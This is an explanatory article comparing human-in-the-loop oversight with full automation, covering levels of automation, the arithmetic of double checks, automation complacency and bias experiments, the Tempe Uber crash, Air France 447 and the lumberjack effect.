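# Human-in-the-Loop Partnership versus Full Automation: Trust, Dissent and Error Correction in AI Systems

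## What is being compared, and how is success measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now involved in many decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or when a car should brake. Whoever deploys such a system must also decide what role people will have. People can share the work with the system, approve its output, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong, or leave each decision entirely to it.

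Lawmakers and safety specialists often ask for a person in the process as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define such oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring how a system runs and what it produces, and intervening where a risk calls for action. The problem is older than AI, and researchers have studied for decades how pilots and reactor operators fare alongside automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), written for designers of US aviation systems, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out.

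### One decision under four arrangements

In breast screening, for example, a trained reader examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests or tell her that they show no problem. The clinic might then acquire software that can analyse the same X-rays.

In an active partnership, the reader studies the films and forms her own view before looking at the regions the software has marked. If a mark points to something she passed over, she examines it and reconsiders. In an approval arrangement, the software delivers a finished verdict and the reader signs it. No letter leaves the clinic without her signature, but the signature looks the same whether she studied the films or glanced at the verdict. Although their jobs are very different, both readers are "in the loop", meaning that a person must decide or approve before the system's output takes effect.

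The clinic could instead let the software send the letters while a radiologist "on the loop" follows the results and can stop a letter or call a patient back. The practical difference is that if she is called away, the software's decision stands, whereas a decision would wait for a radiologist in the loop. Under full automation, nobody looks at the individual patient's films, though people still choose the software, audit its results and hear complaints.

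The best-known scale for ordering such arrangements is the ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviews how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9, while at level 10 it ignores the person.

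Approval sits at level 5 and the veto at level 6. Active partnership has no level of its own, because the scale ranks authority and ignores whether the person has thought about the problem before the suggestion arrives. The scale also treats a task as a single unit. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different level. Software that only marks suspicious regions automates much of the early stages but not the choice of action, while software that sends the letters automates all four. The term "degree of automation" combines how much of the task the machine performs with how late a stage it reaches.

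### Noticing an error and putting it right

People who defend human oversight usually have error correction in mind, but correction involves several steps, and one can happen without the others. Suppose the software begins to miss tumours after the clinic installs a new X-ray machine. A reader who spots an unmarked tumour and recalls the patient has detected an error and corrected one decision, but has not found the cause. She may put the miss down to chance, and the software will go on missing tumours in films that her colleagues read less attentively. Finding the cause requires comparing results across many patients, which an engineer with the monthly figures can do better than a reader with one set of films.

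Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone changes or halts individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people watch the system's behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign it. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts. The distinction matters for the case against full automation because a clinic that removes the human reader from individual decisions can still audit the software thoroughly, but it loses the chance to catch an error before it harms the patient.

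An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of human control.

Human-factors researchers sort the mistakes that people make with automated aids into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem that the machine did not flag, as when the software leaves a tumour unmarked and the person reading the scan misses it too. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when the software marks harmless tissue and the reader recalls a healthy patient because of the mark. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental literature and concludes that automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output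 more weight than the other evidence warrants, produces both kinds of error when the aid is imperfect. The distinction fits older warning systems better than it fits much present-day AI. An alarm is either on or off, and its silence is easy to overlook. But when a system issues a verdict on every patient, "no recall" is also advice, so a reader who wrongly follows it has made a commission error, even though the outcome, a missed cancer, looks like the result of an omission error.

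People's trust in a machine is also distinct from their reliance on it. Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, by asking for a rating, whereas reliance is behaviour and shows in the answers people adopt. A reader with a long queue may follow software she distrusts, and another may think highly of it but still overrule it on a film she finds clear. People sometimes rely on a machine too much, treating its suggestions as strong guidelines and looking no further, and sometimes too little, ignoring good suggestions because they dislike automation. Asking clinic staff whether they trust the software therefore reveals little about how many of its errors they let through. Even calibrated trust, which matches the system's reliability in the case at hand, helps patients only if it guides what the reader does.

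### Two tests of successful oversight

Whether human oversight succeeds depends on what it is compared with. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose that oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together perform better than the AI alone, or if they perform no worse than the person alone.

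An arrangement can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100. With an AI that is right in 95, she reaches 88, because she sometimes overrules it when it is correct. The pair passes the second test because it does better than she did alone, but patients would have done better with the AI alone. If the AI is instead right in only 60 cases, she catches many of its errors but adopts others, and the pair reaches 70. That beats the AI alone and passes the first test, but patients would have done better with the physician alone. Both failures occurred in an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which physicians judged heart sounds, the first while the AI was reliable and the second after it had deteriorated.

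*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from synergy. Let H, A and T be the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Augmentation means that the two together do better than the human alone (T > H). Synergy means that they do better than both the human alone and the AI alone (T > max(H, A)), so any pair that achieves synergy also achieves augmentation. The first example above shows augmentation without synergy, and the second shows neither.

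The right standard depends on which alternatives are available. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that augmentation is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not align with human values. Without those constraints, they argue, most people who praise human–AI teams tacitly expect synergy, since otherwise they would use the better of the two alone. This is a strong argument against a standard that accepts either test. A hospital could pass the first test by buying bad software and having physicians correct some of its errors.

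Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, detecting its errors and deciding whether to override them, and full synergy. A percentage of correct answers reflects likelihood but not severity, since it gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary recall. An average can also mislead because the usual methods of assessment can miss cases in which a computer aid makes decisions worse. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) therefore developed a new method in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, and used it to reanalyse a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms.

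### The arithmetic of two checks

Much of the appeal of a human check rests on a multiplication. The share of errors that escapes two checks in a row is the first check's miss rate times the second check's miss rate on what the first one missed:

share escaping both = (miss rate of first) × (miss rate of second, given that the first missed)

If the software misses 10% of tumours and the reader misses 10% of the tumours the software missed, together they miss 1% of all tumours. If she misses half of the tumours the software missed, together they miss 5%. Her overall miss rate could still be 10% in both cases, since a reader who misses half of the tumours the software missed might miss under 6% of the rest. Their separate miss rates are therefore not enough to predict how safe they are together.

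There are two reasons to expect the less favourable figure. One is that some cases are hard for everybody. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a reader who works with software that marks suspicious features on mammograms. Even if the two examine the films separately, the probability that both miss a feature is

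P(M) × P(H) + cov(M, H)

where P(M) and P(H) are the average miss rates of machine and human, and the covariance expresses how far the cases that are difficult for one are also difficult for the other. When the same tumours defeat both, the covariance is positive and more errors escape than the simple product suggests. It can also be negative. Software that is good at exactly the cancers that readers overlook could be very useful, even if it did much worse on most others.

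The other reason is that a reader who sees the software's marks before looking at the films may search unmarked areas less carefully. Strigini and colleagues think that reading the films first and consulting the software afterwards protects better against this, but they doubt that readers always follow this procedure, since the set-up may not prevent them from looking at the films and the marks together.

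Safety engineers have met the same difficulty in nuclear power stations, where one operator error makes the next more likely. The standard method there, known as THERP, assigns each pair of actions one of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are instances of one formula. If k is the probability that the second action fails on its own, and a is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, then the probability that it fails after the first has failed is a + (1 − a) × k. For two checks that would each miss 10% on their own, the formula gives these results:

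| Level of dependence | a | Second check misses, given that the first missed | Share escaping both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The table only illustrates the harm that dependence does. Engineers have used the values of *a* for over four decades without an empirical basis. Yang and Park began measuring them with student operators at a simulated reactor and list estimates between about 0.2 and 1. Each estimate rests on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 runs, and none involves an AI.

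The multiplication also assumes that one catch is enough, which is often untrue when the person has the last word. The model by Strigini and colleagues illustrates this with a numerical example whose values are realistic in order of magnitude but describe no real product. In the example, nine in ten cancers are easy to find and one in ten is difficult. The software fails to mark 10.4% of all cancers, and the reader, using the software, fails to recall 18.9%. Multiplying those rates gives 2.0% as the share of cancers missed by both. Calculating the easy and difficult cases separately gives 4.8%, because the reader misses 46% of the cancers that the software left unmarked and only 16% of the others.

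The remaining 14.1% are cancers that the software marked but the reader dismissed. The clinic could not solve this by recalling every patient with a mark, since such software also marks many harmless features. Better software would not help much either. If it marked every cancer and readers responded to its marks as before, they would still fail to recall 16.6% of the cancers.

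## Why do people stop noticing a machine's errors?

When a person and a machine miss the same errors, it is often partly because the person checks less carefully when a machine is checking too. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes warrant.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". In Hollnagel and Dekker's retelling in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024), designers introduce automatic control because it does a job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working.

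### How checking fades

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes both complacency and automation bias to where people direct their attention. It finds complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the screening clinic, the reader has films to read, reports to dictate and calls from colleagues to answer. Because the software also reads the films, even a diligent reader might spend less time checking them so that she can do the work that nobody else will do.

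The machine's output then begins to replace the search for evidence. The reader would otherwise have to look for signs of cancer and weigh them before reaching a verdict, but the software gives her a verdict at the start, which she can adopt without doing either. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, on five studies of automation bias, distinguishes people who never look for other evidence from people who notice it but discount it because the machine disagrees. Other researchers have described a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people look at the contradictory evidence without taking it in. A record that the reader opened every film is therefore not proof that she checked them.

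Experience then reinforces the habit. If the software is wrong in one case out of 100, she can skip the check in the other 99 without consequence, and each uneventful case makes the next omission feel safer. Seeing an error for herself makes her more careful, at least for a time. But a missed tumour may not be discovered for years, and perhaps then at another hospital. The habit therefore forms most easily when a machine rarely fails and the person who should have caught its errors doesn't find out about them.

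The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

### The founding experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

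After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. High reliability alone cannot explain the difference, because some of the constant routines performed poorly. Predictability seems to matter too, perhaps because people have a reason to keep watching a machine whose reliability changes.

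The researchers also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The failures were therefore visible enough to anyone looking for them, but people had trouble detecting them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight simulated flights, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid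 failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students who had to find every event themselves. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen showed that each instruction was wrong. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

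As the bottom row of the table shows, students did better with the aid than without it, because it helped them on far more events than it hurt them on. But the aid alone was right on 88 events out of 100, and the students who used it scored 88.67. They caught between five and six of its 12 errors but failed on about five events that it had handled correctly. In the terms Vaccaro and colleagues use, this is augmentation with almost no synergy.

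The students in Skitka's study thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated its accuracy but still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, so blind faith does not explain the result either. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had stopped checking may have described their behaviour that way afterwards.

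In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, pairs did no better than students working alone at noticing unannounced events or rejecting wrong instructions. The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

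If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six), both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that. One possible reason, given in Skitka's report, is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In an earlier experiment cited there, groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Both students in Skitka's pairs watched the same display and received the same announcements, and the co-pilot also had sums to do, so the experiment provides little evidence about a second reader who works separately and has no other job.

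Skitka and her colleagues also varied the training and on-screen prompts. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of the aid's wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events, probably because students had no instruction in front of them to verify when the aid failed to report an event.

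All these participants were students, who had little to lose from a mistake. The experiments show that the effect exists and identify some of the conditions that produce it, but their percentages should not be applied to a hospital or a cockpit.

### Rare errors are harder to find

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, even if they keep looking. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), with a task that resembled luggage screening. Participants missed the target object 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only one image in 100 did.

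People stop noticing errors partly because they learn from experience how long a search is worth continuing. After many images with nothing in them, they give up sooner and need stronger evidence before saying they have found something.

In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that people miss rare objects because, after pressing "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row, they sometimes press it by reflex and realise their mistake at once. When participants could correct their previous answer, the problem largely disappeared. But in later experiments with more difficult images, people still missed many rare objects even when they could correct themselves.

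The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test cases to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the readers missed 30% of the cancers. When readers saw the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

For someone overseeing an AI system, the rare object is the system's error. As the system improves, its errors become rarer and the overseer becomes worse at finding those that remain. Better software can still make patients safer. If the figures from the luggage task applied to oversight, a system that erred in half of all cases would leave 3.5% of cases wrong after the human check (50% × 7%), while one that erred in 1% would leave 0.3% (1% × 30%). Nearly all of that improvement would come from the machine, and the human check would remove a smaller share of its errors than before.

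### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often an ideal operator would check the instrument, then show that the person checked it less often.

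A simple calculation shows why the ideal may be very little checking. Suppose a check takes one minute and finds 80% of errors, and an error that nobody catches costs 200 minutes. If the machine errs at rate p, a check saves on average

p × 0.8 × 200 = 160p minutes

At an error rate of 5%, the one-minute check saves an average of eight minutes. At 0.1% it saves about ten seconds, so the check takes roughly six times as much time as it saves. The break-even point is an error rate of 1/160, or about 0.6%. Below that rate, a person saves time by no longer checking every case.

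This argument is sound within its limits, and it fits the 1993 experiment quite well. When monitoring was their only task, participants could watch the system display without neglecting anything else, and they did. When they also had to fly, every glance at the display took attention from the steering. The argument is less convincing for the wrong instructions in the 1999 experiment. The students thought the aid's instructions were wrong almost one time in five, and they could have checked the relevant gauge with a glance. But they faced no penalty for pressing a wrong button, so even that result does not refute Moray and Inagaki.

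Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey came closer to the required test in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They recorded which system readings people consulted before accepting an automated diagnosis, and found that people consulted fewer than they needed to verify it. This method measures checking directly rather than inferring it from missed failures. However, complete verification is a stricter standard than the best use of limited time, and the calculation above shows how much the two can differ.

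The defence also assumes that the person knows the error rate. In the example, she would need about 600 error-free checks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below the break-even point. Few people count their checks, and a run of 50 good results feels like plenty of evidence.

Error rates can also change. Suppose the machine errs in 0.1% of cases and the person sensibly checks only one case in 20. New equipment then raises the error rate to 5%, which is high enough to make every case worth checking. She will detect an error in only one case in 500 on average (5% × 1/20 × 80%), and by the time she finds the first, the machine will have made about 25. Checking so few cases was reasonable at the old rate, but it also removed most of her chances to learn that the rate had changed. The calculation therefore leaves out part of the value of a check, which also provides information about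 the machine.

The defence also fails when other people bear most of the harm from errors. If the person who checks bears only 20 of the 200 minutes, her break-even error rate rises from about 0.6% to 6.25%. At an error rate of 5%, she gains by skipping a check that would have saved eight minutes overall. Skipping it is rational for her but bad for the patient, so reduced checking can be rational without being acceptable. An employer who sets a quota of cases per hour can create the same conflict even if no one on the staff is careless.

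### Is complacency an explanation or a label?

Some critics reject the concept of complacency itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a "folk model", a common-sense notion that passes for a scientific one. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into parts that researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

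The first two charges are easiest to see in an accident inquiry. An investigator might say that a pilot overlooked a failing instrument because he had become complacent, when her only evidence of complacency is that he overlooked the instrument. If he had noticed it, she would have called him vigilant. Her explanation fits either outcome and doesn't show why he was looking elsewhere. Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

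Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the field's concepts. They argued that these concepts are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings. If researchers can measure a concept separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain, the explanation need not be circular.

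The dispute has continued since both papers were published. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the profession against newer critics, describes the 2004 critique of situation awareness as "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply. Hollnagel and Dekker broaden their criticism in their 2024 article, arguing that the field treats human variability as a liability, although systems work only because people adapt to conditions that designers failed to foresee.

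"Thoroughly debunked" is too strong where complacency is concerned. The 2008 reply set out to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust, and a successful defence of those concepts does not automatically extend to complacency. Experiments provide better support. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied the working conditions and found that people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant and they had competing tasks. A prediction of that kind could have turned out false. But it concerns groups of people under known conditions, so an investigator cannot attribute a particular accident to complacency merely because somebody missed something. She needs separate evidence of what the person was doing and of the circumstances that made complacency likely.

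### The Tempe crash

Investigators had such evidence after a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The operator behind the wheel was on the loop, meaning she was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Uber had also disabled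 the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was in control. The design therefore depended on the operator to handle such emergencies.

A camera facing the operator recorded her glancing down repeatedly during the trip towards her mobile phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

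An employer cannot prevent complacency simply by removing a monitor's other duties. In the 1993 study, people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but they worked in half-hour sessions while an experimenter watched. Monitoring was also the main task of the operator in the Tempe crash. She was alone at night in a car that usually drove itself without incident, and she gave herself a second task that competed for her attention.

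The argument that reduced checking can be rational hardly applies here. Uber was testing an experimental system, so nobody could know its error rate in unusual situations, and the operator's inattention harmed a pedestrian rather than the operator.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies only partly to the NTSB's report, because the NTSB blamed Uber as well as complacency. It found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators badly and had no adequate means of dealing with their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard against her inattention. The students in the crew experiment did no better with a partner, but their partners had sums to do and were not told to watch the pilot, whereas a second operator in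 the car could hardly have missed a television programme. Managers could also have reviewed the recordings from the camera inside the car, but they rarely did.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

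## What must a person know and be able to do to take over?

The operator in Tempe had looked away from the road, but even an attentive person may be unable to take over. Taking over also requires an accurate picture of the situation and the skill to act on it, and both can fade while a machine does the work. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. When automation fails, people who have been supervising it respond more slowly and less well than people who have been doing the task by hand.

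In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gives several reasons why people may struggle to take over from a machine. They may not notice that something is wrong, or may notice it without understanding what it is. They may also have lost the manual skill that the machine replaced.

### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the field its standard account of what a person must know to take over. She defines situation awareness in three levels, which are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A pilot who reads the altitude and airspeed has level 1. She reaches level 2 if she realises that the aircraft is flying too slowly for that altitude, and level 3 if she foresees that it will stall (its wings will lose much of their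 lift) unless she lowers the nose.

Automation can weaken level 1 by giving people less reason to look, as in the complacency experiments, and by hiding signs they would otherwise notice. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side, but the autopilot was compensating, and the crew overlooked how much it was correcting. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered control.

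Level 2 becomes harder because the pilot has to understand the automation as well as the aircraft. Endsley's company, SA Technologies, cites the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have been about a quarter as fast. To notice the mistake, they had to know which mode the autopilot was in.

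Wickens argues that when people no longer choose a system's actions, they lose track of its state partly because of the generation effect, the tendency of people to remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. Many automated systems make the problem worse by not showing what they are doing or why.

Foresight depends on the two lower levels and on practice at predicting. Someone who steers by hand makes a small prediction with every movement and sees at once whether it was right. A supervisor gets much less of this feedback and must also predict what the automation will do.

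### Recovery after a failure

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people recover better from an automation failure if they have kept some control. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The researchers compared five arrangements: people decided alone, received advice, approved each decision before it took effect, could veto it, or left everything to the system. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide without it.

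People who had worked with full automation took longer to reach a decision after the failure than people who had worked by hand, and their situation awareness was lower. They still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Intermediate levels of automation reduced the loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out.

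This differs from the complacency in the 1993 flight simulation, where people missed failures because they were busy steering. The participants in the navigation study had no second task. A supervisor who has nothing else to do and is watching the right display may therefore still understand less than someone making the decisions. If so, telling her to pay closer attention will not restore her understanding.

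The results were more mixed when Endsley and David Kaber tried a more complex control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Situation awareness was higher when the computer selected among the options, perhaps because people who no longer had to choose had more attention left for the rest of the situation. But people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had also been carrying out the actions. Awareness and the ability to recover evidently don't always go together, so a designer cannot infer one from the other.

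### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit while the autopilot flew the Airbus A330 at 35,000 feet. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Automatic thrust control disconnected too, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. One copilot immediately took the controls. He made large movements to level the wings and pulled the nose up, so the aircraft began to climb.

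Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speed readings and the protections. He then noticed the climb and told the pilot to go back down. The pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. After 31 seconds, the airspeed display on the left side was working again. After 44 seconds, the wings were meeting the air at an angle of slightly less than 5 degrees, still well short of a stall.

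Two seconds later the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. It was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute when the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection.

Around that moment the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who did not know why the warning had returned could easily have taken the action for a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

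The crew noticed within seconds that their speed readings were unreliable, which was the most important fact, but neither pilot called for the checklist for that problem. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012) summarises the BEA's explanation that the pilots may have thought they faced a much more complex problem, and that none of the messages on their screens gave a clear diagnosis. The pilots never mentioned the stall warning. The pilot who reduced thrust to idle soon after selecting full power may have done so because he took the shaking of the aircraft as a sign that it was flying too fast.

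In Endsley's terms, comprehension (level 2) failed first, which made projection (level 3) impossible. A pilot who understood that the aircraft was losing speed as it climbed could have foreseen the stall. Complacency explains little, since both pilots were attending to the aircraft from the first second. They had less than a minute to build an understanding that a pilot flying by hand would already have had, and startle and turbulence made that harder.

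### The higher the tree

One accident cannot show whether more automation generally makes a takeover worse. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of versions and asks whether the more automated one also had the higher result. Leaving ties aside,

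τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

A value of +1 means that the result rose with every step in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

| Result | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
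| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The evidence that situation awareness declines with more automation is weaker than it looks from the average, because awareness declined in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

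Performance after a breakdown fell most sharply when the machine went from only gathering and analysing information to also recommending or selecting an action. At that point, people can skip deciding for themselves what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The −0.90 figure is unreliable, since apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, but it agrees with what Endsley and Kiris found and with the generation effect.

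If the boundary is real, what lawmakers call human oversight includes cases on both sides of it. In the screening clinic, a reader who signs finished verdicts is as much in the loop as one who only receives marks, but she is on the side where people cope worse when the machine breaks down.

Wickens describes an experiment in which participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours and completed six trials without a fault. On the seventh, wrong coordinates led the arm towards a table, and a warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The guidance line gave part of the autopilot's benefit and did little harm to performance on the failed trial.

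More automation can still be the better choice even if performance drops further when it fails. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves one minute in every hour when it works and loses an extra L minutes in every hour when it fails. If it fails in one hour out of 1,000, people lose time overall only if L exceeds 999. If the harm is injuries rather than lost minutes, the loss from a failure could easily outweigh the gain by that much, but someone has to estimate it. Onnasch and her colleagues found no degree of automation low enough to provide the benefits without worse performance after a failure, which also casts doubt on the common advice to choose a medium level.

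### Does it happen in real control rooms?

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that such results are a poor guide to complex work. They found little sign of the predicted pattern in the four studies with non-student participants, including airline pilots and air traffic controllers. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a decline.

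Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Licensed operators followed test procedures on paper or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computer system. Their performance did not differ between the versions, and their situation awareness improved considerably with more automation. In their full account of the experiment, published in 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

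Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Their main objection was that a valve in the simulated plant failed while the automated system guiding the operators kept working. More help from a working system might well make it easier to deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the help is wrong or disappears.

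They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say how important various readings were in a given state of the plant, which an experienced operator could do from general knowledge without knowing whether a valve was open or closed at that moment. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

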